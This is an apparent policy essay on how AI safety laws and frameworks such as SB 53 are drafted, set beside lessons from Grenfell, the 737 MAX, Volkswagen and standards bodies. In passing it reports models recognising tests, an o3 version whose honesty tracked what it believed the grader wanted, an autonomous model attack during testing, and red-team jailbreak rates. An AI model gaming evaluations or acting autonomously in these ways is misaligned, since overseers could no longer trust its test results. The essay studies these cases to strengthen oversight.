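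The law covers Anthropic as long as it has trained, or started to train, at least one model above the threshold. But most of its duties apply model by model. Its framework has to cover its "frontier models", and it must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified one. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also refers to risk from frontier models, so a false claim about a smaller model's dangers might not violate it.

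Anthropic publishes a system card with each model release, so customers get much of the information that SB 53 would require. This does not show that the company considers its smaller models legally covered, and it could stop publishing cards for them without clearly breaking the law.

### Why legislators chose computing power

The assumption was reasonable when legislators were working on the bill. In early 2025, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that its new model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, would not count as a 10^26 model. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted Mollick's note on his blog, which included the expectation that "future models will be much bigger". A legislator who believed this would have expected the leading models to cross the threshold soon and stay above it.

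One of the Act's findings suggests the same belief. It states that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Legislators had thus considered dangerous models that use less computing power, but they pictured these models as lagging behind the best and did not mention one that advances the frontier while staying under the threshold.

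Bargaining also affected which models the law covers. The committee lists "excluding foundation models that do not meet the compute threshold" among the changes made to address opposition, which suggests that an earlier version covered more models. Legislators may have accepted this exclusion more easily if they thought such models would soon be unimportant.

A fixed threshold covers less as training methods improve. Suppose training a model to a certain level of hacking ability takes 3 × 10^26 operations one year, and better methods cut that number by two-thirds each year. The next year the same ability takes 10^26, which is no longer "greater than" the threshold, and a year later it takes about 3.3 × 10^25. The Act would cover the first company to build such a model but not necessarily a rival that matched it a year later. The rival might be less careful, and if none of its models exceeded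 the threshold, it would have no duties under the Act.

A threshold based on computing power still has an important advantage because developers can estimate that power before training starts and so know whether the law will apply. They can learn what a model can do only by testing it, and a company that did poor testing could escape a threshold based on ability.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed another measure, pretraining loss, as a basis for voluntary limits rather than a statute. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so it reflects better methods as well as more computing. Kaplan supports working on shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, whereas SB 53's count of computing includes every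 stage.

A legislature could combine the two approaches by keeping the computing threshold and also covering any model that its developer releases or uses internally as one of its most capable, whatever the model cost to train. The law would still miss a company that had never crossed the threshold, unless it also covered companies based on their revenue or their models' performance on published tests.

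### Proposals to change the law

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious events, such as breaking into computer systems or reading confidential information, and to keep stronger security throughout. Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions no request to widen the definition of a reportable incident. Without a wider definition, the proposal might have changed little in July, because OpenAI's monitoring had already raised an alert on 27 June and the staff who read it let the test continue. A duty to stop a test after such an alert, or to tell someone outside the company, would have addressed the failure more directly.

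Senator Wiener's public comments are about the law and the incident, not OpenAI's proposal. In July he told KQED that SB 53 was "meaningful and impactful", but that the work was not finished. In September he told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. The bill's text largely supports him. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even without injury or deception. But the bill also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, so it would have had the same difficulty with efficient models.

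The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a similar definition. After the 2026 amendments, according to Arnold and Llerena, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. Those two states' shorter reporting deadline therefore applies only to incidents that meet this definition. New York's new office might use its rule-making power to clarify what counts as deceiving a developer or demonstrating increased risk, but it is less clear that rules could remove a condition the statute imposes.

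California's Act requires the Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider how simple a definition is, whether a developer can tell in advance that it applies, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Kaplan's figures are relevant to this review because they are evidence that the current definition no longer covers every model at the frontier.

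The department can only advise. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covers, but the legislature replaced that power with the yearly report. The definition of a critical safety incident is not on the department's list either. When Mission Local asked about the Hugging Face attack, Governor Newsom's spokesperson said that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but updating the incident definition would take a new bill.

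## What went wrong in other industries when a safety rule relied on an unstated assumption?

Regulators in building, aviation and car manufacturing have rewritten safety rules after a disaster or scandal exposed an assumption behind them. Investigators of the Grenfell Tower fire in London could read drafts of the rules and question the people who wrote them, access that is missing for most AI frameworks.

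### Grenfell Tower and the word "filler"

On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats, and killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the concrete tower in thin panels of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely, between two aluminium sheets. In the *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report* (2025), the UK government's response to the inquiry, the deputy prime minister apologised for the state's failure to keep the residents safe.

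English law required external walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire". Builders consulted government guidance called Approved Document B to learn what was adequate. For tall buildings, a diagram in the guidance recommended that the wall's surface meet a standard called Class 0, which mainly concerns how flames spread across a surface. Paragraph 12.7, in its 2006 wording, also recommended materials of "limited combustibility" for "any insulation product, filler material (not including gaskets, sealants and similar) etc."

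A panel with a metal surface could meet Class 0 whatever its core was made of. Whether the guidance allowed such panels on a tall building therefore depended on whether the core counted as "filler material".

Brian Martin and Anthony Burd, the officials behind the wording, said that "filler" included the core of a cladding panel. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry (2024) traced the word to a 2005 fire at The Edge, a block of flats in Salford, where flames climbed from a second-floor balcony to the top of the 19-storey building within ten minutes. The building's aluminium panels had polystyrene cores. The existing limit on insulation did not cover the polystyrene because it was used to stiffen the panels, not to insulate. The fire's investigators called it "a low cost filler".

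Martin first suggested a limit on "insulation or any other material" in wall cavities, but he and Burd decided that this would rule out too much. Peter Apps, who reported on the hearings for the trade magazine Inside Housing, gives timber-framed construction as an example. The draft released for public consultation in July 2005 mentioned only insulation. The National House Building Council (NHBC), the largest building inspection organisation, then asked whether panels with a polystyrene "filler" were acceptable.

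The term "filler material" first appeared in a one-page draft of 22 November 2006. The exception for gaskets and sealants followed in December, as the final proofs went to press. The officials consulted neither the industry nor the independent committee that normally reviewed changes.

Obviousness explains only part of this. The word had no settled technical meaning, and the inquiry found that Martin himself did not clearly understand it. He and Burd had deliberately kept it broad to cover uses of materials they had not yet come across. They wanted readers to work out for themselves what it covered, and assumed readers would reach the same answer they had.

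Readers had little to help them understand the change. The paragraph appeared under the heading "Insulation Materials/Products", and neither the department's list of main changes nor its circular to building inspectors mentioned the new words. Martin accepted that the department had made the change quietly to avoid a fuss.

### How the wording survived until the fire

Most of the industry thought the paragraph was about insulation. David Metcalfe of the Centre for Window and Cladding Technology, an industry body, could not recall meeting any construction professional who read it differently. The inquiry concluded that an ordinary reader would not have understood the words to cover a panel's core.

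Martin received several warnings about this in the three years before the fire:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | Specialists at an industry meeting find it unclear whether "filler" covers panel cores | A scientist at BRE, a building research organisation, agrees to raise a published clarification with Martin but never does; Martin reads the minutes and does not pursue it |
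| June 2015 | NHBC asks what "filler" means | Martin declines to give a formal view and describes the Salford fire |
| January 2016 | After a tower fire in Dubai, a senior official asks whether England's rules need attention | Martin replies that a polyethylene core counts as filler, so tall buildings should not have such panels |
| February 2016 | A cladding supplier, Nick Jenkins, writes that many tall buildings do have them | Martin answers that the text is "not really all that ambiguous" |
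| March 2016 | A second industry meeting finds the paragraph poorly written | Martin undertakes to revise it but does not treat the matter as urgent |

Martin told the inquiry that, as far as he was aware, everyone in January 2016 understood that the core counted as a filler. The inquiry called this "demonstrably untrue, even on his own evidence", because people had been asking him about the word since 2013. His belief resembles the curse of knowledge, since he knew what he had meant by the word.

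But he also had reasons to avoid a clear answer. The inquiry thought he was worried that manufacturers might sue if he named products, and worried that a clarification might reveal how the words had got into the guidance without consultation. He also said that the government's policy of cutting regulation made it almost impossible to get anything done. Officials, like companies, can therefore benefit from leaving their own text vague.

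### What clearer guidance would have prevented

If the paragraph had named the cores of cladding panels, it would probably have kept polyethylene panels off many tall buildings. Professionals at the 2014 meeting were surprised to hear that "filler" might include the core, which suggests they had been trying to follow the guidance as they understood it. Jenkins wrote that customers rarely asked for panels in the safer fire class he believed the paragraph required.

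The same paragraph plainly covered insulation, but even this clear wording didn't stop builders from putting combustible insulation on tall buildings. Kingspan, a manufacturer, claimed that its K15 foam was suitable for them. From 2008, a certificate from the British Board of Agrément, which assesses building products, also wrongly stated that builders could use K15 in accordance with paragraph 12.7. NHBC's inspectors relied on the certificate for years. When Martin learned of this in 2014, he presumed that it affected perhaps a hundred buildings.

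The inquiry attributed most of the errors in the Grenfell refurbishment to incompetence, carelessness and a failure to take responsibility. It found dishonesty in a few cases, mainly involving manufacturers of building products. A company willing to mislead its customers about a product can do so even under a clear rule.

The assumption behind Class 0 had already been questioned, and better drafting would not have made the government act on its own evidence either. In 1999 a parliamentary committee recommended that all cladding systems be either non-combustible or proved safe in a full-scale fire test. The government kept Class 0 as an alternative. In 2001 it paid for a full-scale test in which panels with polyethylene cores burned violently, but it did not publish the result. The same research programme tested 11 products sold as Class 0, and only four met the standard.

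### How England rewrote its wall rules

In December 2018 the government moved the main requirement from guidance into law. Regulation 7 of *The Building Regulations 2010* (2010), as amended, now applies to buildings with homes or similar accommodation and a storey at least 18 metres above the ground. Any material that becomes part of the external wall must meet European fire class A1 or A2-s1, d0, unless it is on a list of exceptions, such as seals and window frames.

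The new regulation applies the limit to every material that the list does not exempt, so no one has to decide first whether a panel core counts as "filler", as they did under the old guidance.

In 2022 the UK government also banned the type of panel used at Grenfell from the external walls of all new buildings and buildings undergoing work, whatever their height. *External walls, balconies, and ban on combustible materials* (2026), a proposed revision of the Health and Safety Executive's guidance, gives the definition. A banned panel is no more than 10 millimetres thick and has at least two metal layers and a substantial layer of material that releases more than 35 megajoules of heat per kilogram. Polyethylene releases about 46. Because the definition uses measurable limits, a laboratory can determine whether a panel is banned without asking what the drafters meant.

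Precise rules need updating. Since 2018, the government has had to add exceptions for fibre optic cables and parts of sunshades. Numerical limits also leave gaps. A panel 11 millimetres thick with the same core falls outside the ban, although other provisions will often rule it out. HSE would help close such gaps by applying fire classes to "all the components" of a wall, including on many buildings that regulation 7 does not cover.

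### The 737 MAX and the four-second pilot

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reported that investigators suspected the same cause in both. A single faulty sensor had wrongly indicated that the aircraft was about to stall, and software called MCAS responded by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

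Boeing's safety case for MCAS depended on pilots noticing and correcting a fault in the system. The assumed reaction time came from guidance that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had written for test flights. When test pilots simulate a fault, they have to wait before reacting, because an airline pilot would need time to notice it. Under the guidance, they were not to begin recovery "until 3 seconds after the recognition point", and manufacturers often allowed one second for recognition.

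The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other countries' or regions' aviation authorities, found that manufacturers seemed to have turned this waiting time into a prediction. They assumed that an airline pilot would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so by the time the pilot responded it would have moved

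0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

which a pilot should have been able to overcome. If the pilot needed eight seconds, the movement would be twice as large.

The reviewers found no studies that supported the one-second and three-second figures. The three-second figure dates to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer than the guidance allowed, even when they were expecting the event. Test pilots also know which fault is coming and what to do about it. Yet manufacturers had to justify the recognition time they assumed only if it was less than one second, so they could use the standard assumption without providing evidence for it.

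Boeing also relied on FAA guidance that a pilot "will take immediate action to reduce or eliminate high control forces". It concluded that several false activations of MCAS would be no worse than one, because the crew would undo each before the next. The crews in both accidents did not respond that way. A faulty sensor could set off other warnings at the same time and distract the crew. Their operating manual also did not describe MCAS, because the description had disappeared from the draft around early 2016.

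Nine days after the first crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that gave crews a procedure for regaining control of the stabiliser. This first fix still relied on the assumption, and the second aircraft crashed four months later.

### What a better rule on reaction times would have changed

The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended a duty to justify every assumed reaction time. This would probably have exposed the problem, because Boeing would have had to put ordinary airline crews in a simulator with a false MCAS activation and the warnings that came with it. The review also recommended that the FAA base its own figures on scientific studies, and that test pilots wait as long as those studies showed was realistic before reacting.

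Other failures had less to do with this wording. Boeing designed MCAS for high-speed turns and later extended it to low speeds, where it was much more aggressive. The reviewers found no documented safety analysis of the software after that change. MCAS also did not follow Boeing's own instructions for safe design, which put removing a hazard ahead of relying on a pilot to deal with it. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, while Boeing's unit for certifying its own work on the FAA's behalf had about 1,500, some of whom showed signs of undue pressure.

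In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about MCAS. If the group had known how MCAS behaved at low speed, it might have required pilots to learn about the system. A jury acquitted one of the two technical pilots in 2022.

The reviewers found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the existing rules when they treated the MAX as a version of the older 737 rather than as a new aircraft. Christopher Hart, who chaired the review, wrote that for complex systems "compliance with every applicable regulation and standard does not necessarily ensure safety".

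Boeing had to change the design before the aircraft could fly again. The FAA (2022) identified the use of a single sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of stabiliser movement as separate safety issues. The new software compares readings from two sensors, activates once per event, and leaves the crew able to control the aircraft with the control column alone. Pilots still have to respond to faults, but a slow response is much less dangerous.

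The general rules changed more slowly. An advisory group had proposed an update to the rule on safety assessments in 2001, and the reviewers urged the FAA to speed up its work on it. The FAA adopted the new rule in August 2024.

### Volkswagen and the predictable test

Volkswagen's diesel cars had to pass a laboratory emissions test, run on rollers at a fixed pattern of speeds. American and European law also prohibited "defeat devices", features that weaken a car's emission controls in conditions drivers can reasonably expect in normal use. Both allowed exceptions, including one for protecting the engine from damage.

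The drafters had therefore thought of cheating and banned it. But they assumed that a car that was clean in the laboratory would be about as clean on the road, and that officials would notice if it was not.

In a notice of violation dated 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described how Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the time the engine had been running and the air pressure. The car ran its emission controls fully during a test, but on the road it emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

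Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment. Regulators then pressed Volkswagen for more than a year before it admitted what the software did. Volkswagen had installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

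Volkswagen passed the test with software that the rules explicitly banned, and it hid the software because it knew regulators would not approve it. A more carefully worded ban would probably not have stopped the company.

Other manufacturers came closer to literal compliance. In 2016 the UK Department for Transport published tests of 37 diesel models. It found no software like Volkswagen's in other companies' cars, but the newest models emitted on average about six times the European limit on the road. Many cars reduced their emission controls in cool weather, which their makers defended under the exception for protecting the engine. In 2022 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that the exception cannot cover a device that would have to operate for most of the year. Clearer wording might have settled that point much earlier.

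A road test addresses both problems because it measures the pollution the law is meant to limit. European officials had been working on one since 2011, so the scandal probably strengthened the reform but did not start it. From September 2017, new models had to pass a test on public roads with measuring equipment on board.

Negotiators bargained over how far emissions in the new road test could exceed the laboratory limit. The laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides was 80 milligrams per kilometre, and the first road limit was 2.1 times that, or 168. The higher limit gave manufacturers time to adapt and allowed for less accurate measuring equipment. From 2020 the factor for new models fell to 1.43, or about 114 milligrams. Because these limits were explicit, critics could see exactly how much the rule allowed and argue that it was too much.

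To make its tests unpredictable, the EPA told manufacturers a week after its notice that it might test any car under conditions that drivers could expect in normal use. Software can't easily recognise a test if its designers don't know what the test will be.

### What the three repairs have in common

| | English wall rules | 737 MAX | Diesel cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main repair | Fire classes and measured heat content took the place of the word "filler" | New software made safety depend less on a pilot's speed | A road test joined the laboratory test |
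| How an outsider could check | Burn a sample in a laboratory | Simulate a failed sensor | Fit measuring equipment to a car and drive it |
| What could still go wrong | A manufacturer misreports a test | Another system relies on an untested reaction time | A car pollutes more in conditions outside the road test |

Every repair went beyond clearer wording. Each gave outsiders something to measure and moved the measurement closer to the harm. Regulators also broadened what they examined, from the wall's surface to every material in it, from one piece of software to the crew and aircraft together, and from the car on rollers to the car in traffic.

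The responses differed in how they handled the original assumption. England removed the need for it, so nobody now has to guess what a drafter meant by "filler". Aviation authorities can't avoid making assumptions about pilots, so the reviewers asked manufacturers to prove them. The car regulators left the ban on defeat devices almost unchanged and improved their chances of catching violations. The right fix depended on whether people had misunderstood the rule, the rule had rested on a guess, or somebody had broken it.

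The AI rules have similar weaknesses. OpenAI explained its disputed clause on internal use only when it needed the exception for a model, much as Martin explained "filler" to the industry ten years after he wrote it. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's monitoring relied on staff to recognise the danger, as MCAS relied on pilots. A fixed test could also mislead regulators about a model like the later version of o3, whose honesty depended on what it believed its grader wanted.

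AI differs from these cases in two important ways. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognised the test, so the threat of punishment could have deterred them. An AI model can learn during training to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so varied and realistic testing is more useful than a ban. AI regulators also have no equivalent of the laboratory measurement that now defines a dangerous panel, because there is no agreed way to measure most dangerous abilities. They could still borrow the aviation reviewers' proposal, since a company can give its evidence for an assumption before anyone has agreed on a threshold.

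## How do standards bodies write requirements that can be checked?

Standards bodies write for readers who will never meet the drafters. A factory in Poland may make nuts for bolts from a factory in Vietnam, and the parts have to fit even though the two firms share only a document. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish these standards for industry, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes them for the internet. All three also have rules for their own drafters, including one on the meaning of capital letters.

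### Words with fixed meanings

ISO and IEC set out their drafting rules in Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives. The 2021 edition still seems to be current, because extracts from this year's Part 1, translated by Japan's standards bodies (JISC/JSA, 2026), refer to it. Under Part 2, a requirement conveys "objectively verifiable criteria", and nobody who deviates from them can claim to conform. An older definition in IAEA's *The definition of Quality as consensually agreed by 2005 (ISO 9000)* referred only to "criteria".

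Drafters must leave out requirements that nobody can verify. Part 2 also bars subjective phrases such as "sufficiently strong" and "of adequate strength". An ISO editor would therefore send back OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, SB 53's item on the "adequacy" of safeguards, and the EU Code's many uses of "appropriate".

Another rule is to specify results rather than methods. A drafter might require a door to hold back fire for 60 minutes and let the manufacturer choose the material. The trade groups that opposed detail in SB 53 feared that the law would tie companies to outdated methods, and specifying results avoids most of that problem.

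The verbs matter too, and ISO and the IETF define them differently:

| Word | ISO and IEC | Internet standards |
|---|---|---|
| shall | A requirement | An absolute requirement |
| must | A constraint from outside the document, such as a law | An absolute requirement |
| should | A recommendation | Do this unless there is a good reason not to, after weighing the consequences |
| may | A permission | Optional |

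Under either set of definitions, a company commits to nothing by writing that it "may" do something it could do anyway. For example, xAI lists metrics that it "may utilize", and OpenAI "may solicit" outside input under its legal framework.

Scott Bradner defined the requirement words used in internet standards, such as "must", in RFC 2119 in 1997. He wrote in the abstract that these words "are often capitalized" but did not specify whether a lowercase "must" had the same force, and readers disagreed. *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (Leiba, 2017) settled the question by specifying that only words in capitals carry the defined meanings.

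The fix established only that the key words keep their ordinary English meaning when they are in lowercase. A sentence can be binding without using any of the key words, so a reader who meets a lowercase "must" still has to judge from the context whether it imposes a duty.

### What makes a requirement good

ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 (2018), a standard for engineers who specify software and other complex systems, lists nine qualities of a good requirement: necessary, appropriate, unambiguous, complete, singular, feasible, verifiable, correct and conforming (to an agreed style). INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, explains several of these. For instance, a necessary requirement serves a higher-level need, and a singular one states only one thing.

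A requirement can have some of these qualities and lack others. For example, xAI's limit on dishonesty is easy to verify but arguably unnecessary, because it has so little to do with losing control of a model. A drafter who cares only about verifiability may choose whatever is easiest to measure.

Engineers also have rules for single sentences. The software vendor Altium reproduces rules that require the active voice, with the responsible party as the subject, and forbid escape clauses such as "as appropriate" and "where possible". Clemson University's *Guideline* explains that exceptions cause trouble because someone eventually has to decide what would prove that the requirement was met. In one of its examples, a fire alarm must always sound when it detects smoke, "unless the alarm is being tested or the engineer has suppressed the alarm", so an engineer could comply by suppressing the alarm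 permanently.

Real systems need exceptions, since someone has to be able to test a fire alarm. A safer exception would specify who may silence the alarm, for how long, and who watches for smoke in the meantime. OpenAI could have been as explicit by writing its condition on long-range autonomy next to the safeguards that the condition limited.

Standard 29148 also includes outlines for specifications, with a heading for "Assumptions and dependencies". An engineer might write there that a pump's rated life assumes clean water. An AI developer could use the same heading to write that its test results hold only for the version tested, or that an alert protects people only if staff read it within an hour. The heading would prompt drafters to look for their assumptions, though it would not itself reveal the ones they had never noticed.

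ISO's quality management standards define a requirement broadly enough to include expectations that nobody wrote down. A requirement is a "need or expectation that is stated, generally implied or obligatory". ERA's *Requirement*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, adds that "generally implied" refers to custom or common practice. A tenant's expectation that a smoke alarm will contain a battery is a requirement in this sense, even if the lease doesn't mention it. According to a note from the 2015 edition of ISO 9000, which ERA also reproduces, a company may need to meet an expectation that isn't stated, implied or obligatory in order to satisfy customers. ISO's *Quality management* (2026) replaced that edition in May and modified some of the definitions.

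The narrow definition in Part 2 describes what a document can require. The broad one describes what customers need, so a manager can use it to find needs that a contract left out. It works less well for judging whether an AI company broke a rule, because the industry is too young to have many settled customs. Leading developers commonly attack their own safeguards before a release, so an outsider could call that common practice. But OpenAI's alignment tests before internal use date only from 2026, and nobody could yet call such tests customary across the industry.

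### Rewriting one clause of SB 53

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to reviewing the adequacy of its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The table rewrites this requirement in stages, and each row keeps the wording of the rows above it. The example uses invented numbers and covers only public release and only safeguards against cyberattacks.

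| Added | New wording | Cheapest way to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Describe the approach to reviewing adequacy | Publish the sentence "a manager considers whether safeguards are adequate"; the manager then considers it for a minute |
| Who acts | A review team that does not report to the launch managers shall review the safeguards | A team of one reads the launch managers' summary and agrees with it |
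| Which model | The review shall cover the version that customers will get, with the same filters and settings | The same person reads a summary about the right version |
| Method | The team shall have outside testers attack the safeguards for 700 hours | The testers find 20 ways through, and the team calls that adequate |
| Pass mark | The safeguards pass if the testers find no universal jailbreak | The team runs the test a month after release |
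| When | The team shall finish the test before release | The safeguards fail, and the company deletes the results and releases the model |
| Record | The team shall keep the logs, and the developer shall publish the results | The company publishes the failure and releases the model the same day |
| What follows a failure | The developer shall not release the model until the safeguards pass | The company repeats the test, changing nothing, until a group of testers happens to find nothing |

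The first two additions achieve little, because even a careful reviewer still sees only a summary. The method is the first addition that costs the company a substantial amount, since 700 hours of testing at $200 an hour would cost $140,000. The last addition matters most, because without it every earlier step could reveal problems and nothing would change as a result.

The figure of 700 hours comes from the tests of GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards, in which attackers found a complete universal jailbreak about once in 230 hours. If discoveries come at random at that rate, the chance that equally skilled testers find none in 700 hours is

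e^(−700/230) = 0.048

or about 5 percent. Safeguards as weak as those would therefore rarely pass by luck. But if the company may repeat the test up to five times without changing anything, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − (1 − 0.048)^5 = 0.22.

The company also has an easier way to pass, which is to hire unskilled testers, like the groups in OpenAI's campaign that reported no universal jailbreaks. A final version has to deal with both problems. It also puts one requirement in each sentence, as INCOSE advises:

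1. Before releasing a model, the developer shall appoint a review team whose members do not report to anyone responsible for the launch.
2. The team shall have at least five outside testers attack the version that customers will get, with the same filters and settings, for at least 700 hours in total.
3. Each tester shall have earned a reward from another developer in the past year for reporting a jailbreak.
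4. A universal jailbreak is one method of attack that obtains prohibited answers to all six requests on a list that the team fixed before the test.
5. The safeguards pass if the testers find no universal jailbreak.
6. The developer shall not release the model until the safeguards pass.
7. After a failure, the developer shall block every jailbreak that the testers found before new testers repeat the whole test.
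8. The team shall keep the logs of every test for five years.
9. On the day of release, the developer shall publish the hours spent and the jailbreaks found in every test.

An auditor with the logs, the contracts and the testers' payment records could check nearly all of this without asking what anyone meant. But a determined company could still find gaps. Its team could choose six requests that the filter blocks especially well. A jailbreak that works on five of the six doesn't count, although it would be very useful to a criminal. The company could also pass the test, release the model, and loosen the filter a week later.

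Following the drafting rules also doesn't show whether zero is the right pass mark. GPT-5.3-Codex would almost certainly have failed this test. If OpenAI was right that its other layers of protection made the release safe enough, the clause would have delayed a useful product for little gain in safety. But because the clause gives a precise number, critics can at least see it and argue against it.

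### How drafters find gaps after publication

Since 2011, the IETF has required a specification to be widely used and to have at least two independent implementations that work with each other before it can become a full Internet Standard. Requiring two implementations tests the text. If two teams build software from the same document and their programs can't communicate, one team has made a mistake or the teams have read a sentence differently.

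An AI developer could copy this with little effort. It could give two groups of evaluators the same framework and test results, keep the groups apart, and ask each whether the model has crossed a threshold and what the company has to do next. The groups would probably have disagreed within a day about Anthropic's phrase on compressing two years of progress into one, since readers soon found two meanings for it. They would probably have disagreed about OpenAI's clause on internal use too.

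The method fails when both groups fill a gap in the same way. Two teams of AI specialists would both assume that a filter has to work and miss that the text doesn't require it. One group should therefore include outsiders, such as a lawyer to fill in the last column of the table above.

ISO and IEC have just changed how they handle questions about a published text. Rossi (2026), in *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*, announced a common process for "clarifications" from 5 October 2026, which replaces IEC's older interpretation sheets. Under the new Part 1 of the Directives, from ISO/IEC (2026), it works like this:

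1. A national standards body, a testing organisation or another eligible body sends in a question, with a draft answer.
2. The committee's chair and secretary decide whether an explanation is enough or whether the text itself needs changing.
3. If an explanation is enough, a group of experts accepts the question and has four weeks to answer it. If the experts can't agree, the parent committee takes it up at its next meeting.
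4. ISO or IEC posts the answer on its website.
5. At the next revision, the committee works the answer into the text.

A clarification must not add or change a requirement. If the wording is accidentally ambiguous and could lead someone to apply the standard wrongly or unsafely, the committee can propose a correction instead. ISO or IEC then publishes a list of the changes with the corrected text.

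England's building guidance had no such process. A prompt public answer to NHBC's 2015 question about "filler" would have reached builders two years before the Grenfell fire. AI companies don't have one either. If outsiders could have asked OpenAI in 2025 what its clause on internal use meant, the company would have had to choose an interpretation before it knew which one it would need.

The internet community also publishes reports of errors. RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* lists two for Leiba's memo on capital letters. In one, a reader pointed out within weeks of publication that a singular noun had a plural verb, and an editor saved the correction for a future update. Editors rejected the other, but it stays on the page, so later readers can see what confused someone.

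Scheduled revision catches problems that nobody reports. In May 2027, ISO and IEC will replace their systematic reviews with stability dates. Each standard's date will mark the end of the period in which readers can expect it to stay the same. According to ISO/IEC, that period can last at most five years for a first edition. Before the date arrives, the committee has to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw the standard, and each confirmation can add up to 12 more years. A company can revise its safety framework whenever it likes, which is quicker, but it can change a rule that has become inconvenient as easily as it can fix a gap that a reader found.

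### What precision costs

SB 53's item on reviewing safeguards is about 20 words long, and the rewritten version is about 165, for one kind of risk and one kind of decision. Rewriting all ten topics this way, for several risks each, would turn two pages of statute into a manual. Legislators would struggle to read it, and a small company might need a consultant to follow it. Details are also easy to miss in a long text, as happened with the single word "filler" in guidance that professionals consulted every day.

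Precise texts become outdated quickly, and standards bodies are slow to replace them. Rossi explains that under the new rules, a project has 36 months to reach approval, and an international standard can get one extension of up to a year. If a committee had started work when Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, a 36-month limit would have expired in September 2026, by which time Anthropic had reached version 3.4.

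ISO and IEC have faster options, such as the Publicly Available Specification, which a committee can issue after a single eight-week vote by simple majority. It lasts at most six years, and then the committee must convert it into another kind of document or withdraw it. For a text that needs frequent changes, such as a list of known attack methods, ISO and IEC can appoint a maintenance agency or keep the standard as a database. An AI rule could put the duty to test in a law, and the testing hours, pass mark and testers' qualifications in a specification that expires unless someone renews it. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), a guide to writing documents that inspectors can use, likewise lists requirements, test methods and the rules for running assessments as separate kinds of content.

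Every definition also creates a cutoff, such as the 10-millimetre limit in England's panel ban or the six requests in the illustrative clause. Vague wording has no such cutoffs, which is one reason to keep some of it, as long as someone other than the company decides what it covers.

Part 2 tells drafters to leave out requirements that nobody can verify. Strictly applied, this rule would keep a standard from requiring that a model behave in use as it does under test, an assumption nobody can fully verify. A drafter can instead require something related that can be measured, such as a published figure for how much a model's honesty changes with its beliefs about the grader. But readers may then mistake that figure for assurance that the model behaves the same way in use.

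### How far AI standards have come

The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in December 2023. It is a management system standard, so it regulates how an organisation runs its work rather than what its products can do. An organisation must assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, decide what to measure, how and when, and keep records of the results. An independent body can certify that it has done so, and Anthropic obtained such a certificate in January 2025.

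These requirements are verifiable in Part 2's sense, because an auditor can see whether a company chose a method and kept the records. In the table's terms, the standard covers a named organisation, a schedule and a record, but leaves the method and the pass mark to the company. A developer whose filter fails half the time could conform if it measured and recorded the failures and handled them as its own procedures require. This is partly deliberate, because a hospital that buys a scheduling tool can use the same standard as a company that trains frontier models, and no single pass mark would suit both.

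The European specification TS 104 223, which the standards body ETSI published in 2025, is closer to a checklist. It covers the security of AI systems and assigns each duty to a named party, such as the developer or the operator. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Developers have to test the security of their models before releasing them, but the specification doesn't set a score that a model has to reach.

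In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for standards to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Once the Commission accepts a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025. That October they adopted emergency procedures to finish the main standards by the end of 2026, and the first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment. A month later the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, partly because the standards weren't ready.

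Those standards cover particular uses of AI, so they would do little to stop a general-purpose model from helping someone build a weapon. For the most capable models, the Act lets companies rely on the Code of Practice until a European standard exists.

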